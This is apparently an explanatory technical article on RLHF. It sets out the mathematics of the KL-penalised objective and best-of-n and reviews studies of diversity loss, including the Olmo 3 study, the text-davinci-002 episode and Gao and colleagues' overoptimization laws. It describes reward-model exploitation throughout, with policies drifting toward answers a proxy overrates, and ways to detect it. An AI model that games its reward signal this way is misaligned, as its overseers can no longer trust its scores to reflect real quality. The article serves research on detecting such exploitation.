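# Telling reward-model exploitation from harmless loss of variety in RLHF-trained language models

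## How reinforcement learning from human feedback narrows a model's outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. Developers use it near the end of training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus. After RLHF, a model usually gives less varied answers. For example, a user who asks several times for a short story gets several versions of much the same story. The model may have settled on better answers, or it may have drifted towards answers that its reward model, the program that stands in for human judgement during training, scores too highly. The same training objective can produce either outcome, and one can calculate from its exact solution how much narrowing to expect.

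### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a base model, which has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. They fine-tune it on demonstrations (prompts paired with good answers), a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The resulting model serves as the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it means the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

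Annotators then pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing a good answer. In an example Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset of human feedback, the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer.

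A reward model turns many such choices into numerical scores. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the scores are equal, a has a 50% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 73% if a scores 1 point higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score has no meaning on its own. Comparing scores from two reward models therefore requires putting them on a common scale first.

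The proxy reward is the score from the trained reward model. The gold reward is the score an experimenter treats as the truth. It comes from people, or from a stronger reward model whose score the language model is never trained to maximise.

### The objective and its exact solution

The simplest plan would be to change the policy until its expected proxy reward is as high as possible. The best policy on that plan puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, however small the lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) locates the pressure to collapse in exactly this term. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With π for the policy being trained and ρ for the reference policy, RLHF maximises

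E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, ρ)

where the expectation runs over responses y from π, and the positive number β sets the price of drift. The KL divergence is

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / ρ(y))

The KL divergence compares how likely a response is under the policy with how likely it is under the reference policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. If the policy always gives one response, and the reference policy gave that response a 1% chance, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

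Entropy measures how spread out a single distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) · log π(y)

The policy's entropy equals log k when k responses are equally likely and falls to zero when one response has all the probability. Entropy and KL divergence are related but not interchangeable. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) expresses minus the KL divergence as the policy's entropy plus the average of log ρ(y) over its responses, where ρ is the reference policy. The KL penalty thus favours variety and, separately, responses that were already likely under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives 90% of its probability to one response, a policy can put all its probability on that response, and so have zero entropy, with a KL divergence of only about 0.1 nats.

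The policy that maximises the objective has a closed form:

π_β(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of the following proof. Substituting the formula into the objective yields β log Z − β · KL(π, π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π_β.

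Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this solution as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π_β is the posterior, which is the old model updated on the assumption that it should score well. On this interpretation, RLHF approximates a target distribution, and it can go wrong either because the target is bad or because training fails to reach it. A faulty reward model gives a bad target, but Korbak and colleagues argue that a faultless one may do so too.

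Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π_β(a) / π_β(b) = [ρ(a) / ρ(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

The odds after training equal the odds before training multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference divided by β. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, and the reward model reflects this perfectly. The reward difference is then log(51/49), or 0.04. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the exact solution is as follows.

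| β | Share of the 51% response | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.674 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 98% | 0.090 | 0.603 |
| 0.001 | over 99.999% | about 0 | 0.693 |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the division of opinion, but at β = 0.01 it almost never gives the response that the other half of the population prefers. If the reward model had ranked the two responses the wrong way round, every number would stay the same, but the second column would refer to the wrong response. This is because the formula concentrates probability on whatever scores well, whether or not the score is deserved.

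As β falls, the exact solution's expected proxy reward and KL divergence rise, or stay constant if all rewards are equal, but its entropy does not always fall. For example, if the reference policy gives 90% to a poor response and 10% to a better one, the solution passes through an even split as probability moves to the better response, so its entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats before it drops. As β approaches zero, all the probability goes to the best-scoring response, if there is only one, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, shows. Whether the solution is narrower than human opinion depends on the reward, the reference policy and the human distribution used for comparison, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. With β above 1, the policy in the table would be more evenly split than the people.

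*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes from the same formula that the policy cannot collapse, because an exponential is never zero and so every response the reference policy could give keeps some probability. This is true but of little practical use. In the last row of the table, the 49% response keeps a probability of about four in a billion billion, so nobody will ever see it.

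### Best-of-n

There is a way to push a model towards high reward without training it. Draw n responses from the reference policy, score them all, and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This is best-of-n, and researchers like it for experiments because the amount of optimisation is a single whole number. Papers commonly give its distance from the reference policy as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

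which comes to 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The derivation is instructive. Rank every possible response by reward and let u be the fraction of the reference policy's probability that lies below a given response. Under the reference policy u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The rewards themselves have dropped out, and only the ranking remains. A sensible reward model and an absurd one produce the same KL divergence at the same n.

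*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound, though much earlier work had treated it as an equality. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The formula grows without limit as n increases, but the best-of-n policy can at most always give the better output, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference policy. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws will rarely contain the same one twice. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition. Short answers, and prompts on which the reference policy is already narrow, may not, and when they don't, the formula overstates how far the policy has moved.

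Reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights generally leads to a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n does. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes this comparison for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the algorithm most commonly associated with RLHF. Comparisons between the two methods should therefore not assume equal KL.

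### Narrowing that needs no reward error

The simplest reason a model's outputs lose variety is that some answers are better than others. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints for each stage of training. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety mainly by how much the responses differed in meaning. On story writing, the two fully trained models, Think and Instruct, lost about 63% of the base model's variety but won more than 97% of comparisons with it. The judge was another language model, so these wins are a proxy for quality. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured how much of the loss remained after excluding wrong answers. Less than 10% remained for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, so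 nearly all the variety lost there was among wrong answers. The figure was 57 to 64% for mathematics and 83% for IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions.

Their stage-by-stage figures also suggest that reinforcement learning does not account for all the lost variety. The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety at supervised fine-tuning, on reasoning traces from only two teacher models, and its reinforcement-learning stage restored 4%. Instruct lost 38% at fine-tuning, another 23% at direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model), and 5% at reinforcement learning. That last stage used automatic correctness checks with no KL penalty, so it is not RLHF in the strict sense. Still, a reference policy may well be narrow before RLHF begins, and KL divergence from that policy does not measure the variety lost in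 earlier stages.

The objective, rather than any improvement in the answers, causes the 51% response to take 98% of the outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this is the usual situation. A mode here is a cluster of good responses, and mode collapse is the loss of all clusters but one. Under commonly used settings, they say, the target distribution itself has a single peak, so even a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce a narrow policy. They name two such settings.

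The table shows the case of weak regularisation. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) give β = 0.001 as a value at which effectively one solution survives.

The result is different when verifiable rewards are equal, as when an automatic checker gives 1 to every correct solution and 0 to everything else. Suppose the reference policy uses one correct method 20% of the time and another 0.2% of the time. The reward difference between the two is zero, so the exponential equals one and the odds stay at 100 to 1 for every value of β. Strong training removes the wrong answers and leaves a policy that uses the common method 99% of the time. The objective does not penalize the rare method, but it also does not correct the reference policy's bias toward the common one. GX-Chen and colleagues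 propose raising the reward of good but rare responses by just enough to cancel this bias, and report gains in both quality and variety on language models and on models that design molecules.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence. Training on the policy's own samples minimises reverse KL, KL(π, π_β), where π is the policy and π_β is the target. Reverse KL penalises the policy for giving responses that are unlikely under the target, but hardly penalises it for missing some of the target's peaks. The paper therefore recommends approximating forward KL, which swaps the two distributions. This explanation has some merit for real training runs, which stop short of the optimum, because a response the policy no longer samples cannot provide any signal to raise its probability. But both divergences reach zero only when the policy equals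 the target, so if the target has one peak, the optimal policy will have only one under forward KL too.

Using forward KL in the penalty changes the target, but it does not preserve variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that all strategies other than the best then keep a combined share of at most β times their original share, divided by the gap in reward. With a gap of 1, β = 0.01 and an original share of one half, that limit is 0.5%. This reduction is far less severe than an exponential one, but it still leaves little variety.

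The reference policy can distort a target even when the reward is perfect and β is 1. By the odds formula, if people prefer *b* to *a* by 60 to 40 and the reference policy favours *a* by 95 to 5, the trained policy will still produce *a* 93% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this preference collapse. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the reference policy's odds between the two were very often close to all or nothing, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because a response's probability is a product over its words and shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If so, much of the imbalance is between long and short texts rather than between majority and minority opinions, and their experiment is weaker evidence about lost opinions than their theorem would suggest.

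Finally, sampling noise alone can narrow a model's outputs. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that entropy tends to fall when a model repeatedly trains on its own samples with the same reward for every response, even though no response gains probability on average. Suppose chance shifts a policy split 60 to 40 by ten points, with either direction equally likely. Its entropy goes from 0.673 nats to either 0.693 or 0.611, which average 0.652, a little below the starting value. Over thousands of updates, such losses add up. The paper's proof requires a technical condition on the shape of the entropy along each update, which real networks may not always satisfy, but the trend also appeared in its experiments, even with a reward of −1 for every sample.

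### Three cases

All this leaves three outcomes to keep apart, and one training run may contain all of them on different prompts.

*Benign entropy reduction* is a loss of variety that occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that are actually better, and gold reward rises. The wrong programs that the model no longer writes on HumanEval are a clear example.

*Proxy exploitation* occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that the reward model overrates, so that gold reward falls or fails to rise. If proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls, researchers call this stage of the run overoptimization.

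*Loss of valid alternatives under a correct reward* covers the 49% response and the rare but correct method. The reward model's scores are correct, so there is no error to exploit, but the policy has stopped giving answers that were as good, or very nearly as good, as the ones it kept. Expected reward doesn't measure this loss because it averages the scores of individual responses. A policy that always gives the same good answer gets the same score as one that alternates among ten equally good answers, even from a perfect judge.

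Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why variety matters even to someone who needs only one good translation: a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and a choice informed by many samples is often better than the single most likely output. The Olmo results support the second reason. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most frequent of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Think had less to gain because it was already far more accurate, at 93% against the base model's 56%. But gains also differed between two models that both scored about 49% on a set of algebra problems. Voting raised one model's accuracy by 15 points and the other's by 7, and the model that gained more had twice the variety among its correct answers.

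Work on reasoning models shows the same loss in another measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Training on verifiable rewards raises pass@1 but can lower pass@k for larger k, according to the studies that *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model tried fewer different answers to questions it had not yet solved after reinforcement learning than the base model had. Training had rewarded no answer to those questions, so the narrowing had carried over from the problems the model could solve.

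## Why low diversity does not show that a reward model is being exploited

Entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities are, not on which responses have them. If two responses swap probabilities, entropy stays the same because the sum that defines it has the same terms in a different order. But the swap changes the average gold reward unless the two responses were equally good.

### Equal entropy, opposite results

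Suppose the reference policy gives each of four responses a probability of 0.25. Their gold rewards are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, so the average gold reward is 0.50, and the entropy is log 4, or 1.386 nats. The reward model gives a proxy reward of 2 to one response and 0 to the other three. With β = 1, the exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the favoured response's probability by e², about 7.39, then rescales all four probabilities to sum to one. The favoured response ends with a probability of 7.39/10.39, or 0.711, and the others with 0.096 each.

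| Gold reward of the favoured response | Entropy after (nats) | KL from reference (nats) | Average proxy reward after | Average gold reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.918 | 0.468 | 1.42 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.918 | 0.468 | 1.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.918 | 0.468 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.918 | 0.468 | 1.42 | 0.19 |

A developer who sees only entropy, KL divergence and proxy reward cannot tell the top row (benign entropy reduction) from the bottom row (proxy exploitation). When the reward model favours the 0.6 response, gold reward rises even though the reward model ranks that middling response above the best one. The KL divergence is the same in every row because the reference policy is uniform. With an uneven reference policy, it would also depend on how likely the favoured response was under that policy.

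Exploitation can raise entropy instead of lowering it. If a model gives one response 90% of the time and a worse one 10% of the time, and the reward model overrates the worse one, training will shift probability toward it. Entropy then rises until the two responses are equally likely. A developer who checks only for falling entropy would miss this.

### What diversity measures capture

Researchers usually estimate diversity from samples because nobody can list every response a language model might give. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured variety among the responses to each prompt and, separately, variety across prompts, using one response per prompt. In their slides on the work, Kirk and Mediratta say that distinct n-grams measure form, embedding spread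 measures topic or content, and a metric based on natural language inference (NLI) measures logic.

| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Uncertainty about the next token (a word or part of a word) | Many wordings of one idea keep it high |
| Distinct n-grams | Number of different runs of one to five words, adjusted for length | Same weakness |
| Embedding spread | Average distance between responses after another model has turned each into a vector | Differences the other model ignores |
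| NLI diversity | Another model judges whether responses contradict or imply one another | Errors and incoherence count as variety |
| Variety across prompts | Any of the measures above, with one response per prompt | A single fixed answer to each prompt |

Entropy over whole responses is the entropy of their meanings plus the average entropy of the wording for a given meaning. A model that always writes the same plot, in 1,000 equally likely wordings, therefore has higher entropy (6.9 nats) than one that writes ten plots in ten wordings each, all equally likely (4.6 nats), though most readers would call the second model more varied. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affect the two differently.

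Measures of diversity can disagree widely. In the Olmo 3 study, Karouzos and colleagues found that on story writing the distinct-n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while embedding spread fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Had they used only n-grams, they would have reported a large gain in variety. Think's reinforcement-learning stage reversed the pattern, lowering n-gram scores on nearly all tasks and raising embedding spread on most.

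More diversity can also mean more mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer school mathematics problems without first reasoning in writing, its NLI diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell by 18 points. Embedding spread did not change. They attribute the rise in NLI diversity to varied wrong answers.

### Less variety, better answers

Kirk and colleagues were among the first to measure diversity and quality together at each stage of the RLHF pipeline. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and also tested it on news articles. For instruction following, they used models that another group had released. GPT-4 judged each output by comparing it with a reference answer.

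Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and new inputs, and that its advantage grew as the test inputs moved further from the training data. RLHF also produced much less varied responses to any one prompt, and on some measures its responses to different prompts were more alike. The less varied model was therefore also the better one by GPT-4's ratings. Kirk and colleagues checked these ratings against human preferences, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 had the same errors as the reward model. But they compared only finished models, so their results don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have scored even higher.

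Reinforcement learning does not always narrow a model this much. Karouzos and colleagues tested some Olmo models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and these kept 93% of the base model's embedding spread on average. But they were much less accurate than the fully trained models, and their stories beat the base model's only about half the time.

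The same study includes a real case similar to the four-response example. On GSM8K, where Think was highly accurate, its 16 answers were about as varied as 1.3 unrelated answers would be. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, Think lost 79% of the base model's embedding spread. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers lowered accuracy there, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the models converging on the misconception. Concentration therefore helped on GSM8K and hurt on TruthfulQA, but the TruthfulQA result does not point to an exploited reward model either, since taking the most frequent answer lowered accuracy for every model tested.

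### Correct rewards can narrow a model too far

When an automatic checker marks every answer correctly, any harm from narrowing must have a cause other than reward error.

In *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) call sharpening moderate if no correct type of answer loses probability, and over-sharpening if at least one does. They prove that the exact solution of the objective gives only moderate sharpening when all correct answers earn the same reward. In practice, however, training estimates the objective from a few samples, and a correct answer missing from those samples can lose probability.

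For example, suppose a model solves a problem by correct method A 60% of the time and correct method B 10% of the time, and is wrong the other 30%. In a batch of eight attempts, six use A, two are wrong and none uses B. (B will be missing from 43% of such batches.) Training scores each attempt against the batch average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Fan and colleagues' formula for the policy that best fits this batch, with β = 1, then gives these shares:

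| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct method A | 60% | 76% |
| Correct method B | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong | 30% | 16% |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, but B becomes rarer, only because the model did not happen to use it. A single training step moves only part of the way to this solution, but the rarer B becomes, the more batches will not include it.

Fan and colleagues demonstrated the collapse in a tiny classifier with two correct labels for one input, "Cat" and "Persian". The classifier always settled on one label, and which one depended on chance early in training. Larger batches delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on that input also lowered the probability of the correct label "Siamese" for a similar input that was not in the training data. Their language-model experiments are weaker evidence of harm because they report only each method's best checkpoint,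 which cannot show a later decline. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* provides some of the missing evidence. With equal numbers of samples, a language model trained with reinforcement learning eventually solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did. That should not happen if training on one question had no effect on the others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how training went from helping to harming a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model over 20 epochs, or passes through the training problems. For the first five epochs, accuracy rose on both the training problems and a separate validation set. After that, the success rate on training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but validation accuracy stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, average pass@1 went from 37.3% at epoch 5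 to 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their explanation starts from the formula for pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem the model solves with probability p. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, p is roughly 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the policy on the solutions it samples most. This argument is slightly overstated for very hard problems, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success may get lucky once in eight attempts even though its pass@256 is only about 23%. An experiment by Chen and colleagues still supports the general account. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

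### Similar falls in entropy, different consequences

Entropy can also collapse before training uses any reward. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) gave two coding models different amounts of supervised fine-tuning, then the same reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives averages over three runs for the shortest and longest fine-tuning that both models received before RL.

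| Model | Fine-tuning epochs | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

Longer fine-tuning roughly halved the entropy of both the Qwen and DeepSeek models and improved their pass@1. It undermined the reinforcement learning that followed for Qwen but not for DeepSeek.

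Aphale and Liu trace the difference to the training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against others in the same group. If all eight answers in a group pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from them. This happens with probability (1 − p)^8 + p^8, which exceeds one half when the success rate p is below 8.3%. In one run, the success rate of the longest-tuned Qwen model had dropped to 2% by step 200, so 85% of groups taught the model nothing. DeepSeek's success rate started far above 8.3%.

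The size of Qwen's failure is less certain than the table suggests, because the gap after training shrinks to 4.4 percentage points (59.7% against 55.3%) with 128 samples per problem instead of 20. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only where the answer starts, so their figure reflects the model's uncertainty about its first token, not how much its finished programs differ.

They also tried to restore entropy to the longest-tuned Qwen model by label smoothing, which spreads a little of the training target's probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. In the single run they report, the smoothed model had the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning (60%), but its best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was the lowest (21.4%). Their explanation is that smoothing adds probability to tokens whether or not they lead to a correct program, so raising entropy does not by itself give a model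 useful alternatives.

### Constant entropy in image models

Image generators show the reverse mismatch, in which diversity collapses while the usual entropy measure stays flat. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies flow-matching models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. In the version used for reinforcement learning, each step adds Gaussian noise of a preset size to a mean that the model computes. A Gaussian's entropy depends only on its spread, and training changes only the means, so the entropy of each step cannot change.

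A model that generates many different living rooms can thus have the same step entropy as one that always generates the same living room. Tan and colleagues found that step entropy stayed constant during training while variance fell in both the pixels and the features the reward model uses. Step entropy can miss this loss of variety because it is only a stand-in for the entropy of finished images, which researchers cannot practically calculate for these models.

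Their remedy is to measure entropy in a space of image features. For learned rewards, they take those features from the encoder of PickScore, a reward model for images. This saves computing power, but it makes the measure a poor independent check, because it cannot detect any variety that PickScore's encoder does not capture.

Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to policy-gradient training's tendency to concentrate on a single high-reward region. Chen, Hu and colleagues, in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar narrowing in closely related diffusion models, but attribute it to biases in the reward model. They call it a form of reward hacking and give uniform styles and overexposed pictures as examples. A fall in variety fits both explanations equally well. The better evidence for exploitation is that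 the favoured pictures are overexposed, and that they report that correcting the reward signal preserved variety and brought the results closer to human preference.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, published in 2022 by a researcher writing as janus, describes odd behaviour in OpenAI's model text-davinci-002. The model gave nearly the same reply every time it was asked "are bugs real?", to the effect that there is no one answer. It often put more than 99% of its probability on a single next token. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, while the older model davinci spread its choices much more evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

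Janus also tested whether text-davinci-002's replies lacked variety only because the sampling temperature was too low. Raising it to 1.4, which flattens the next-token probabilities, made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent. Even after edits to the middle of a reply, the model often returned to almost the same final sentence.

The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF". Janus then learned from several credible sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and added a correction. OpenAI had mentioned in a sidenote to its announcement that it used a "similar but slightly different training method" with the same human feedback data. The method was supervised fine-tuning, partly on model outputs that people had rated highly. Human preferences had therefore shaped the training data, but reinforcement learning had not pushed the policy towards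 high scores from a reward model.

Janus mistakenly attributed text-davinci-002's strikingly low entropy to RLHF, which seemed a satisfying explanation because reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy. Over several months, janus discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people, and nobody corrected the assumption. The observations were sound, and janus's post cites other cases in which RLHF does seem to have produced the same kind of collapse. But low entropy was not enough to identify RLHF as the cause, since supervised fine-tuning can produce it too. The comparison with davinci was also flawed because text-davinci-002 had a different base model, code-davinci-002, so some of the difference may have had nothing to do with fine-tuning.

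Someone who blames low entropy on an exploited reward model assumes even more than janus did. They assume that reinforcement learning caused the loss of variety, and also that the reward model gave overly high scores to the responses that became more likely.

### Choosing which outputs to inspect

Diversity measures are still useful for deciding where to look for exploitation. A developer can sample the reference policy and the trained policy on the same prompts, rank the prompts by how much variety their responses lost, and group similar responses to the top-ranked prompts. The largest groups are the dominant modes, and people can then judge whether those responses are good enough to be so common.

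If embedding spread has fallen but distinct n-grams have not, the model may be repeating one argument or stance in different words. A fixed template is more likely if distinct n-grams have fallen but embedding spread has not. Low variety across prompts deserves special attention because a good answer normally depends on the question, although a harmless house style also lowers the score. None of these measures shows which views have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model can keep a wide statistical spread while losing whole perspectives, so reviewers also need to compare its outputs with the reference policy's.

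Cut-offs for such a ranking do not transfer easily. Aphale and Liu flagged any model whose entropy before reinforcement learning was below 0.18 nats, a cut-off they had set from their Qwen results. In the run they used for calibration, it flagged three of the five Qwen models but missed the one fine-tuned for 3.8 epochs, which had the second-worst average result after reinforcement learning. A policy can also move towards overrated answers without losing entropy, so an inspection should include some randomly chosen prompts on which variety has not fallen.

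## The gap between proxy reward and gold reward

Diversity measures cannot show whether the favoured answers are good, so researchers also track both proxy reward and gold reward during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked both and fitted curves to the rise and fall of gold reward. Much later work on overoptimization builds on their experiment.

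### A reward model in place of people

Tracing such curves takes far more human judgements than researchers can afford, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. Their experiment had four steps.

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained models on human comparisons, and treated its score as the gold reward.
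2. A GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The gold model's scores decided which answer in each pair counted as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons, of which they kept back 10% for testing.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model.
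4. They optimised a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time, by PPO or by best-of-n. As they increased the optimisation, they recorded the average proxy score and the average gold score of the policy's answers.

The design cannot capture differences between the gold model's preferences and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as its main limitation.

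### Putting the scores on one scale

The two rewards must be on a common scale to calculate the gap between them. Gao and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on the initial policy's answers from all of that model's scores, so every curve starts at 0. They also scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

In step 2, the label always favored the answer the gold model scored higher, however small the difference. An answer with a 51% chance of being preferred therefore got the same label as one with a 99% chance. Proxies trained on such labels have the wrong degree of confidence, and their scores can be spread too widely or too narrowly. To correct this, Gao and colleagues also multiplied each proxy's scores by the constant that brought its predicted preferences closest to the gold model's probabilities on a validation set.

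These adjustments were all made after the experiments. They affect the gap but not the best-of-n results, because best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers. Doubling all the proxy scores, for example, would widen the gap without changing any answer. The point at which gold reward stops rising doesn't have this problem, since multiplying gold reward by a positive number can't move its peak.

### The two laws

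Gold reward first rose and then fell, while proxy reward went on rising. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Then gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. In both laws, α determines the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation erodes it. This β is unrelated to the β that weights the KL penalty in the RLHF objective.

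Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances into the laws gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
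| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values invented for illustration), gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. It falls to 0.83 at 8 nats and returns to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples. So a policy past its peak may still be much better than the one it started from. Measuring improvement over the whole run can give a different result from measuring it over the latest stretch of training.

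Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker because they chose its formula after seeing all the data, although they did check that a fit to the early part of each curve extended to the later part. The reinforcement-learning law also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not expect it to hold for very small changes to the policy.

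Gold reward peaked higher and later with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same size.

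They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward. It grew roughly in proportion to d when d was large, but the full curve bent too much for a straight line to fit. The laws therefore describe only gold reward, so we can't get a law for the gap by subtracting one formula from the other.

The curves are also averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much less orderly. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples it was an answer about a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and with 30,000 an answer about a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). On this prompt, then, gold reward fell and later recovered. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, which is the correct answer, so a learned gold model is not always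 reliable.

### Two ways for a proxy to be wrong

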